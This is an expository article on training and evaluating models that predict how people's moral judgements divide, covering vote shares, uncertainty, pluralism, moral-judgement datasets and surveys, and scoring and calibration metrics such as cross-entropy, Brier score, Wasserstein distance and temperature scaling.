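# Learning Distributions over Human Moral Judgements from Annotation and Survey Data

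## What it means to predict a distribution of moral judgements

Some machine learning models take a short description of something a person did and predict how other people would judge it. The simplest return one answer, while others return a distribution, which gives the share of people in a group who would choose each possible answer.

Suppose a man refuses to lend his sister his car for a weekend, although he has no plans to drive it. Ten people read the story, and six call the refusal acceptable while four call it unacceptable. A computer system could output a verdict, such as "it's okay", as Delphi does (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). It could output the majority label, "acceptable", which means only that more people chose this answer than the other. Or it could output the distribution, 60% acceptable and 40%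 unacceptable.

The verdict and the majority label can be the same word, but the verdict "It's okay" is about the refusal, while the majority label is about the ten readers. The label summarizes the readers poorly, because a story that all ten judged okay would get the same one.

For a long time, few dataset builders worried about this loss. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes the usual practice of assuming that every question has one true answer and treating variation between annotators as noise to be minimised. Plank objects that much of this variation is genuine. That seems especially likely for moral questions. One or two of the four critics may have misread the story about the car, but misreading is unlikely to explain all disagreement about what siblings owe each other.

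A few terms are needed from here on. The story about the car is an *item*, the thing people judge. Each of the ten readers is an *annotator*, a person whose judgement of an item someone records, whether that person is a paid worker, a forum user or a survey respondent. The *population* is the larger group for which the annotators stand in, and the *judgement distribution* is the share of that population that would give each answer. Nobody observes it directly. What researchers have is the *vote share*, the proportion of collected answers that chose an option. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compute it separately for each dilemma, which comes to

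$$s(y) = \frac{c(y)}{N}$$

where *c*(*y*) is the number of annotators who gave the answer *y* and *N* is the number who judged the dilemma. For the car and the answer "acceptable" this is 6/10. When a model learns from vote shares instead of from one answer per item, the vote shares are its *soft labels*.

Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the population's share. If six of them choose an answer, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so a population that splits evenly, or three to one, could easily have produced that result. In *SCRUPLES*, the first large dataset for this task, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) therefore treat the votes as random draws. They want a model to predict the probability that a randomly chosen member of the community gives a certain answer.

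### Describing judgements and making them

*Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on the cognitive science of the subject, distinguishes the word's normative sense (what actually is good or bad) from its descriptive sense (what people judge to be good or bad). *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the early preprint on Delphi, gives an example of each. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, while "Abandoning babies is bad" is a prescriptive claim, about how to behave.

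Predicting a distribution of moral judgements is a descriptive task. A prediction of 60% is wrong if a good survey of the population finds 30%, and we can check this without settling the ethics of lending cars. Lourie and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that people have to decide which norms to build into machines, and that machines separately need some ability to anticipate the norms of the communities they operate in, which is what their dataset is for.

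How much we can learn from a distribution about what *is* right depends on our view of ethics. Moral realists, in Barrett's account, hold that there are moral facts independent of what people think. If so, a community can be wrong even when its vote is unanimous. On Durkheimian and cultural evolutionary views, what is moral is whatever people agree on. But a 60 to 40 split is not much agreement, so even on those views the vote does not settle the case of the man with the car.

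In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) doubt that systems trained on moral judgements stay descriptive. They argue that such a model can at best match what a poll of the same people at the same time would have found. They also argue that a system that issues moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement ranks some states of the world above others. They seem to be right about Delphi, the system they criticise, since a user who reads "it's wrong" has received a prescription. The objection has less force against "60% of these forum users would call it acceptable", which is the kind of thing a pollster reports. Talat and colleagues themselves allow that representative data of this sort might help to measure a population's views, if researchers justify the method against surveys and other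 established tools. But a programmer could turn the description back into a verdict by adding one line of code that prints "okay" whenever the share exceeds 50%.

### How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, or *logit*: the higher the score, the likelier that token is to come next. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

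$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here *z* is the raw score, and the sum runs over all the options so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the prompt tells the story of the car and ends with "The refusal was", and for simplicity that each answer is a single token. If "acceptable" scores 2.0 and "unacceptable" scores 1.6, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.95, and the softmax over these two answers gives 0.60 and 0.40. The model also gives some probability to other words, such as "rude", which a researcher can leave out by applying the softmax only to the listed answers. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses this method on several content-moderation models, with their scores for "yes" and "no".

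In the formula, 0.60 is a probability about text, not a share of people. There is some reason to expect the two to be connected. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual training objective pushes a model towards the distribution of speech in its training population, so more text from a community ought to give a better representation of it. One still has to measure how closely that representation matches the community's judgements.

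The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only the differences between them, so scores of 12.0 and 11.6 give the same 60 and 40 percent as scores of 2.0 and 1.6.

### Two meanings of 0.5

The model might give the refusal a probability of 0.5 because the population is evenly split and the model has learned this, or because nearly everyone agrees but the model has not learned which answer they favor. In the extreme case Lourie and colleagues describe, 0.5 can mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks an answer or certainty that half of the people do.

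*Disagreement* is real division among people, and *model uncertainty* is the model's lack of information about how they divide. The broader technical terms are "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains with a coin. More data cannot improve a prediction of 50% for a fair coin, but it does reduce uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a single probability distribution does not distinguish between the two.

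The coin is an imperfect comparison for moral judgement, because the four people who object to the brother presumably have reasons for objecting. A model that also received their ages or their answers to other questions might predict part of the split, so what counts as irreducible depends on the model's input.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate the two cases, again starting with a coin. A model may predict 50% heads because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. With the biased coins, its predictions are right on average but wrong for each coin.

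The same can happen with two hypothetical versions of the car story. In one, the sister wants the car for a beach trip, and 90% of people accept the refusal. In the other, she wants to visit someone in hospital, and 10% accept it. A model that doesn't distinguish between the reasons for the trip predicts 0.5 for both.

The remedy is to ask two people about each item. If the population is evenly split, two people will agree half of the time. In the example with two versions, two people who read the same version agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model trained to predict pairs of answers should therefore raise its probability that the second person says "acceptable" from 0.5 to 0.82 when it is given that the first person said so. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first answer "cheating", and they use the size of the change to estimate how far the model's predictions are from the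 true shares. Their estimate is *p* × (*p′* − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of an answer before the model is given the first person's answer, and *p′* is the probability after it is given that the first person chose that same answer. Here the estimate is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the squared gap between 0.5 and the true shares of 0.9 and 0.1. For an evenly split population it is zero.

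They prove the result for models whose predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Their experiments used ambiguous images, synthetic text and a navigation task, so the method has not yet been tested on moral judgements. The method also needs at least two answers per item. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on only one answer per item can estimate its total uncertainty but cannot divide it into the two parts. Lourie and colleagues, who did work on moral data, instead changed the model's last layer so that the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, represents the model's confidence in the split.

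### Why someone might want the distribution

One use of a predicted distribution is to flag contested cases, such as comments that an automated moderation system should pass to a human because people disagree about them. A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to which cases these are. Yadav tested this on toxicity ratings (not moral judgements), using 142,658 online comments with a recorded fraction of raters who had called each one toxic. For the cheap commercial model under audit, the closeness of its answer to 0.5 had almost no relation to how much the raters disagreed (rank correlation −0.04). Where it gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of raters had said so. Asking the same model about six narrower matters, such as threats and insults, and averaging its uncertainty over them raised the correlation to 0.60. The failure is not universal, since the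 ordinary confidence of specialist toxicity models already followed the disagreement, but anyone who wants to find contested items should check for disagreement directly. Yadav adds that a rater share near 0.5 indicates a contested question of value, not a 50% chance of making an objective mistake.

A distribution can also forecast how a community will react. In one story from Lourie and colleagues, the writer shut the door on an insurance salesperson before he could speak, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven forum users whose votes the dataset records judged the salesperson to be in the wrong. Someone who plans to do the same among those people can expect support, while the man with the car should expect four in ten people to criticize him. A majority label would show only that most people side with both. The forecast holds only for the community that cast the votes, and Lourie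 and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

Russo and colleagues collected moral dilemmas of the sort people now take to chatbots for advice. In one, a supervisor files a disciplinary report on her own sister, a 16-year-old cashier who had just finished her first shift and had not known about a rule on receipts. They argue that hearing a range of views is particularly useful when a case is ambiguous, and that these are presumably the cases where people depend on advice the most. That guess is reasonable, since few people need advice when the answer is obvious. They sort clear cases from ambiguous ones with a consensus scale that runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (full agreement), on which the car example would score 0.6.

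### Three kinds of pluralism

Advice can show a range of views without giving percentages, and a model that can predict disagreement might use its predictions in several ways. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three, which they call kinds of pluralism.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the car, such a model would explain that the man may do as he likes with his own property, and also that family members should help each other when it costs them little. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as a school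 of philosophy or a particular culture. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a stated population gives it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this last aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the population, with *M* for the model and *H* for the humans.

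They illustrate the difference with a city that is considering more car-free streets. The test for Overton pluralism checks whether the model covers the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access. To test steerability, one tells the model to put people with limited mobility first and checks whether its answer does so. The distributional test compares the model's shares for the three positions with the residents' shares, which are 50%, 30% and 20% in this made-up example.

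A model that predicts how moral judgements divide can express its prediction in two ways. It can sample, telling six users in ten that the refusal was acceptable and the other four that it was not. Each user then sees only one answer and does not learn that people disagree. Russo and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own evaluation, which queries a model many times about each dilemma, while real users often get a single reply. The model can instead state the shares, which looks clearly better for advice. Stating them also helps with a weakness of the Overton approach, since a bare list of views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. To remedy this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing the support for each answer, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so.

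If a harmful opinion is common in a population, a model that samples answers in proportion to how many people hold them will repeat it just as often, unless someone first limits which answers count as reasonable. Someone also has to choose the population. A national survey already defines its population, but Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim to have matched human opinion must specify whose opinion, because a national average and the figure for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

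## Where the judgements come from: forums, paid annotators and surveys

For many datasets of moral judgements, the population is whoever answered, such as forum users who chose to comment, students on a research team, or a national sample that a polling firm reached by phone. The questions also differ between datasets, so a vote share of 60% in one can mean something different from 60% in another.

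### Forum votes

Lourie and colleagues took the Anecdotes, the larger part of SCRUPLES, from a section of Reddit where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote by commenting with one of five abbreviations, which mean that the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the reader needs more information. A program counted the abbreviations in the comments. Posts from November 2018 to April 2019 yielded 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. The mean is 19 judgements per story, but the median is eight because some stories received thousands of votes.

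In the portion of the data set aside for tuning models, voters blamed the other person in 54% of their votes, the author in 30%, nobody in 9% and everybody in 5%. The other person may come off worse partly because the author is telling the story.

When Lourie and colleagues checked 625 comments by hand, the counting program had caught 94% of the votes against the other person, but only 86% of the votes that blamed nobody and 78% of the requests for more information. The recorded shares therefore slightly understate the milder answers. Authors also edit their stories in response to comments, and these edits can hint at the verdict. To keep such hints out of the data, Lourie and colleagues used the original text, which a forum bot preserves, although some later voters may have judged an edited version.

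The vote share for an Anecdote estimates how judgements divide among the users who would comment on that story, not among everyone who reads the forum, let alone the public.

### Paid workers and trained students

For the Dilemmas, the smaller part of SCRUPLES, Lourie and colleagues cut the story titles down to bare actions and paired them at random. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the less ethical action in each pair. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library, and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers who judged this pair thought the first action was worse. Each of the 10,000 pairs has answers from five workers who had passed a reliability screening, and the pairs reserved for tuning and testing have five more answers each.

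Comparisons work however strictly each worker uses the word "wrong", but they don't show whether the workers thought either action was wrong. The five workers may have found the remark in the library harmless and the parsley even more so. An even split could come from two camps with firm views or from people who saw no difference and picked at random.

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, asked annotators which moral concerns, if any, each tweet expressed. Their corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators chose from ten concerns drawn from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of morality that pairs five virtues with five vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

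An annotator who labels a tweet "harm" means that its writer objects to some harm, though the annotator may think the writer is mistaken. Annotators who split on a tweet therefore disagree about what it expresses, and a model trained on these labels predicts how people read moral language. Experiments on this corpus are informative about methods for handling disagreement, but they are only indirect evidence about predicting what people think is right.

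The annotators were repeatedly trained undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 annotators, ten of whom placed themselves on the liberal side, but Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23 in the same corpus. About three in five tweets have exactly three sets of labels, and the maximum is eight.

These labels are not all independent, because early in the project the annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed a label afterwards. Hoover and colleagues thought that pushing for agreement would suppress natural variation, so they encouraged annotators to keep to their own judgement. Ren and colleagues found that a small number of annotators labelled most of the corpus, and that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. If two such groups use the label "purity" at different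 rates, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the annotators or the tweets.

### Surveys

Pollsters, by contrast, define a population first and then look for people to represent it. In 2013 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 40 countries about eight matters: extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality, abortion, sex between unmarried adults, alcohol, divorce and contraceptives. Respondents could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue (*What's morally acceptable?*).

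The survey had 40,117 respondents, or about 1,000 per country, according to Sterbenz's *These Charts Show How The World Feels About 8 Moral Issues*. Two papers that compare language models with the survey, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), mistakenly give the number as 100 per country. This error makes the survey look much less precise than it is.

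Pew repeated most of the questions in 25 countries in 2025, leaving out sex between unmarried adults and adding marijuana and pornography. The answers differ widely between countries. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% of adults in Germany and Sweden consider homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. Answers can also change quickly within a country. In Kenya the share of adults who object to divorce fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. A model that matched Kenya's 2013 figure exactly would be off by 29 percentage points in 2025.

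The World Values Survey has a longer list of moral questions. In its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2021, respondents in 55 countries rated 19 topics on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The topics ranged from divorce and euthanasia to bribery, tax cheating and political violence.

Surveys have more respondents, but their items are fewer and less detailed. The two surveys together contain a few dozen short phrases, while the Anecdotes contain tens of thousands of stories. A respondent who rates "divorce" has to imagine the circumstances. One may think of a violent husband and another of a couple who got bored, so some of the disagreement in the results could come from respondents imagining different cases.

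### What a country average leaves out

These surveys record how people divide, but Ramezani and Xu reduce the answers for each topic and country to a single average between −1 and 1, as do Mohammadi and colleagues. This discards the distribution. In 2013, Pew Research Center found that 47% of French respondents considered affairs unacceptable, 40% said they were not a moral issue and 12% considered them acceptable. If these answers count as −1, 0 and 1, France scores −0.35. A country where 67.5% considered affairs unacceptable and 32.5% considered them acceptable would get the same score, though its people would be much more divided.

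Averaging can lose more information on a ten-point scale, where a country of moderates may have the same average as a country split between the two extremes. Mohammadi and colleagues concede that averaging can obscure minority views, but say it was the most feasible approach for their study.

They also replaced answers such as "don't know" with 0 before averaging, so that these would not affect the result. But the scale starts at 1, so a 0 counts as stronger condemnation than "never justifiable". Suppose 90 people give an average rating of 5.5, the middle of the scale, and ten people answer "don't know". The average falls to 4.95, which becomes −0.12 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the country appears to disapprove slightly. These problems come from the processing, not the surveys, so anyone who wants the distribution can still count the individual answers.

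### The Moral Machine

The largest collection by far comes from an online game, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Players see a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident, with one outcome if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and click on the outcome they find preferable. In one example the brakes fail, and either three elderly pedestrians or three passengers die. Each session has 13 accidents, which vary in nine factors, including the number of characters on each side, their age and sex, whether they are crossing legally, and whether they are people or pets. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its players chose to visit the website, so they represent a certain kind of internet user. Only 492,921 of them filled in the optional survey on topics such as age, income and politics.

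The factors combine into millions of possible accidents, so estimating a vote share for each is impractical even with this many players. Awad and colleagues instead used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much one feature changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. If every accident had set the young against the old, about 75% of choices would have favoured the young. However, the 49-point figure averages over very different scenes, and players may well have divided differently over a child who runs into the road illegally than over a child in the passenger seat.

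The game therefore gives strong evidence about general preferences but weak evidence about how people divide on a particular case. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study general preferences. The paper compares 19 language models with players from the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, on six preferences such as sparing the young.

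### Sampling error

If a population is evenly split on an item and *n* randomly chosen people answer independently, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.25 / *n*).

| Answers per item | Where this number occurs | Standard error for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Most tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 0.29 |
| 5 | Most pairs in the Dilemmas | 0.22 |
| 8 | The median story in the Anecdotes | 0.18 |
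| 300 | A subgroup within a national survey | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | One country in Pew's 2013 survey | 0.02 |

Three answers cannot split evenly, and they will be unanimous a quarter of the time even if the population is evenly split. If the population divides 80 to 20, they will be unanimous 52% of the time. So a tweet on which three annotators agree may still be contested. Eight answers are better, but if the population is evenly split, they will still divide six to two or more unevenly 29% of the time.

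Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Whether that is worth the money depends on the purpose. Noisy shares are tolerable for training a model on 30,000 stories, since the errors go in both directions and partly cancel. Someone checking whether the model is right about one story cannot rely on errors cancelling.

The formula also covers only sampling error, the error due to chance in who gets sampled. The Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions, so its worldwide figures have almost no sampling error, but they reveal little about people who would never play such a game. Reweighting can correct for some kinds of imbalance, as long as the data include enough people from each group and record which group each person belongs to.

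### What else moves a vote share

On a forum, people can read earlier comments before they vote. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that reply directly to the story, partly to make the votes more independent. This excludes arguments between commenters, but someone who replies to the story may still have read many other verdicts first. If early votes sway later ones, 800 votes on a story contain less information than 800 separate opinions would, and the formula above overstates the precision of the story's share. The strength of this effect can't be measured from the vote counts, because they don't record what each voter had read.

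The permitted answers can matter even more. The Moral Machine always made players choose whom to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this made people appear to want unequal treatment. They randomly assigned about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of the question. In the version that forced a choice between men and women, 87.7% would save the women. The other version also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did.

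The new option may have been attractive only because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose this option. The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Both versions of the question seem legitimate to me as measurements, but they measure different things. The forced choice brings out a preference that most people would rather not have a car act on.

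Pew's third option, "not a moral issue", raises a similar problem. In Australia 25% of adults call gambling morally acceptable and 43% say it is not a moral issue. A model could defensibly put Australian acceptance of gambling at 25% or 68%, depending on whether the second group counts as accepting it. In 2025 the American questionnaire also differed from the others in wording, using "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable", so comparisons between the United States and other countries on these items are not exact.

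### The same person on another day

People's moral judgements can change within about a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then did so again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. Between the two sessions, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of ratings crossed it.

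People can reasonably change their minds after thinking more about a problem, but those who switch back and forth are probably not doing that. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) looked for such switching by repeating the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one of the harder pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The choices for this pair split 53% to 47%.

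In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, with 52 participants, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs of patients, and at most 1% of the time on the three uncontroversial ones. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The study also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of the patients, and found that people were less consistent when these weights made the two patients nearly equal. The samples are small, and 30 of the 82 people recruited for this study gave too few answers to be included, but the difference between controversial and uncontroversial pairs is large.

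This is less of a problem for vote shares, because Boerstler and colleagues measured changes in individuals' answers, not in the total, and individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. When each annotator votes once, the standard error above already includes this kind of variation. But random switching pulls a vote share towards 50%. If 80% of people usually favour the first patient, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 72%. Some apparent disagreement between people is therefore indecision within individuals, and separating the two requires asking the same people again.

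Predictions about individuals lose more accuracy. Even a model that always predicted each participant's usual choice would have been wrong about one answer in eight on the controversial kidney pairs.

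## How a predicted distribution is scored and calibrated

Suppose 60% of a population would call the brother's refusal acceptable, and a model predicts 90%. Comparing only the majority labels would not reveal this error, because the majority label is "acceptable" in both cases. Several scores compare the full distributions instead. They are sensitive to different errors, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

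### Cross-entropy, Brier score and total variation distance

Let *p*(*y*) be the share of people who give the answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the share that the model predicts. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the answers people chose:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_y p(y) \ln q(y)$$

In the example, 60% of people choose the answer to which the model gave probability 0.9, and −ln 0.9 is 0.105. The other 40% choose the answer to which it gave 0.1, and −ln 0.1 is 2.303. The weighted average is 0.984. A perfect prediction, (0.6, 0.4), scores 0.673, the lowest possible score here. This minimum is above zero because no prediction can give a high probability to both answers, and it equals the *entropy* of the judgement distribution. The difference between the model's score and the entropy, here 0.311, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which many papers report instead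 of cross-entropy.

The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the two distributions:

$$B(p, q) = \sum_y \big(q(y) - p(y)\big)^2$$

For the car this is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Some papers count only one of the two answers, which halves the number.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |q(y) - p(y)|$$

Here it is 0.30, which means the model put 30% of its probability on the wrong answer. Without the factor of one half, it becomes the *Manhattan distance*, which is 0.60.

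These scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the model had predicted 99% instead of 90%, total variation distance would rise only from 0.30 to 0.39, but cross-entropy would nearly double, to 1.85. If the model gave zero probability to an answer that someone chose, cross-entropy would be infinite. A few badly predicted items can therefore dominate a model's average cross-entropy.

Some researchers have moved away from cross-entropy, partly for such reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it after Rizzi and others found that it behaves counterintuitively. They now use Manhattan distance for unordered answers. The four datasets cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, none of which is a moral judgement.

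### Ordered answers

None of these scores accounts for the order of the answers. On a four-point moral scale, suppose 60% of people call an action "fine" and 40% call it "slightly wrong". Two models correctly predict 60% for "fine" but misplace the remaining 40% on the scale.

| | Fine | Slightly wrong | Wrong | Very wrong | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | | |
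| Model A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Model B is further off, since it predicts strong condemnation where people have a mild objection, but total variation distance is the same for both. *Wasserstein distance* is the least probability mass times distance that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. To correct model A, one moves 0.4 by one step, which costs 0.4. Model B needs the same mass moved by two steps, which costs 0.8. On an ordered scale there is a shortcut:

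$$W(p, q) = \sum_{k} |F_p(k) - F_q(k)|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the total share at or below step *k*.

Leonardelli and colleagues use Wasserstein distance for their two datasets with rating scales, and measure the distance between two ratings as the number of steps between them. This treats all steps as equal, which is questionable for moral ratings. On the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, the step from "never justifiable" to 2 may mean more to respondents than the step from 5 to 6. Some sets of answers have no clear order. Pew's "not a moral issue" is hard to place relative to "morally acceptable", and the five Reddit verdicts don't form a scale either. With only two possible answers, Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance.

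### Proper scoring rules

In practice, a score compares the prediction with votes rather than with the judgement distribution itself, so it matters whether the score is a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is best when the model reports the true distribution.

"Acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0. If the true share of "acceptable" votes is 0.6, a prediction of *q* has an expected squared error of 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*² for a randomly chosen voter. This error is 0.33 at *q* = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.24, at the true share. Squared error is therefore proper, as is cross-entropy, but absolute error is not. Expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*, which falls from 0.48 at the true share to 0.40 at *q* = 1, so a model tuned on it would predict unanimous approval.

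The problem shrinks as votes accumulate, but it can remain at the vote counts common in annotated datasets. If a population divides 80 to 20 and three annotators vote, all three side with the majority 51% of the time. A prediction of 100% then has an expected total variation distance of 0.200 from their vote share, slightly better than the 0.205 for the true figure of 80%. Manhattan and Wasserstein distance have the same flaw. This seems to me a good reason to keep the Brier score or cross-entropy as the main measure for items with only a few votes each, even though both have faults.

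Proper scoring rules share the same best prediction but penalize other predictions differently, which can affect training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.043 after training on the logarithmic rule (equivalent to cross-entropy), 0.057 after training on the Brier score, and 0.095 after training on a rule that gives most weight to errors near 50%. The last was barely better than the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and each question had a single true outcome, such as who won an election, so the size of these differences may not carry over to predicting the share of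 people who give each moral judgement.

### Calibration against the majority label

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. One takes the highest probability in each prediction as the model's confidence, sorts the items into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

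Here |*B_m*| is the number of items in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of items. If the model is 90% confident about each of 100 items and gets 90 of them right, these items add nothing to the error.

Calibration error usually compares a model's confidence with how often its top answer matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this makes no sense when people really are divided. If every item in a test splits 60 to 40 and a model predicts exactly that split each time, its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence is always 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4 even though every prediction is perfect. A model that gave the majority answer 100% on every item would have an error of zero.

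They confirmed the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset where 100 people judged each item. The task, *natural language inference*, is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An "oracle" that returned the human vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an error of 0.14, so it looked better than the oracle. The dataset's builders chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on a typical mix of items.

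The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison between two real models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its vote shares. The majority-label model had the lower calibration error against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but the vote-share model had the lower error against the vote shares of the 100 annotators (0.031 versus 0.090). A researcher who looked only at the usual measure, calibration against majority labels, would have picked the wrong model for predicting disagreement.

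Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance between the prediction and the vote shares for each item. They call this a proper scoring rule, which is true when the prediction is compared with the full judgement distribution, and with 100 votes per item the weakness described above hardly matters. They also warn that one set of votes may mix subgroups with different distributions, which a single score for the whole set does not reveal.

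### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the standard repair is *temperature scaling*. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. The model that predicted (0.9, 0.1) for the car would predict (0.75, 0.25) at *T* = 2 and (0.6, 0.4) at about *T* = 5.4. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the answers. Developers fit *T* on items held out from training, usually by minimising cross-entropy.

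Lourie and colleagues recommend temperature scaling before comparing models on moral judgements, so that a model doesn't rank lower only because its probabilities are too extreme. Scaling flattened their weakest baselines' predictions to 20% for each of the five verdicts. This gives a cross-entropy of ln 5, or about 1.609, which appears repeatedly in their results table.

Whether temperature scaling helps depends on the labels used to fit the temperature *T*. Baan and colleagues picked the temperature that gave RoBERTa the lowest calibration error against majority labels. They chose it on the test data to find the best result the method could achieve. The error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because the same temperature flattened the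 predictions that had been right.

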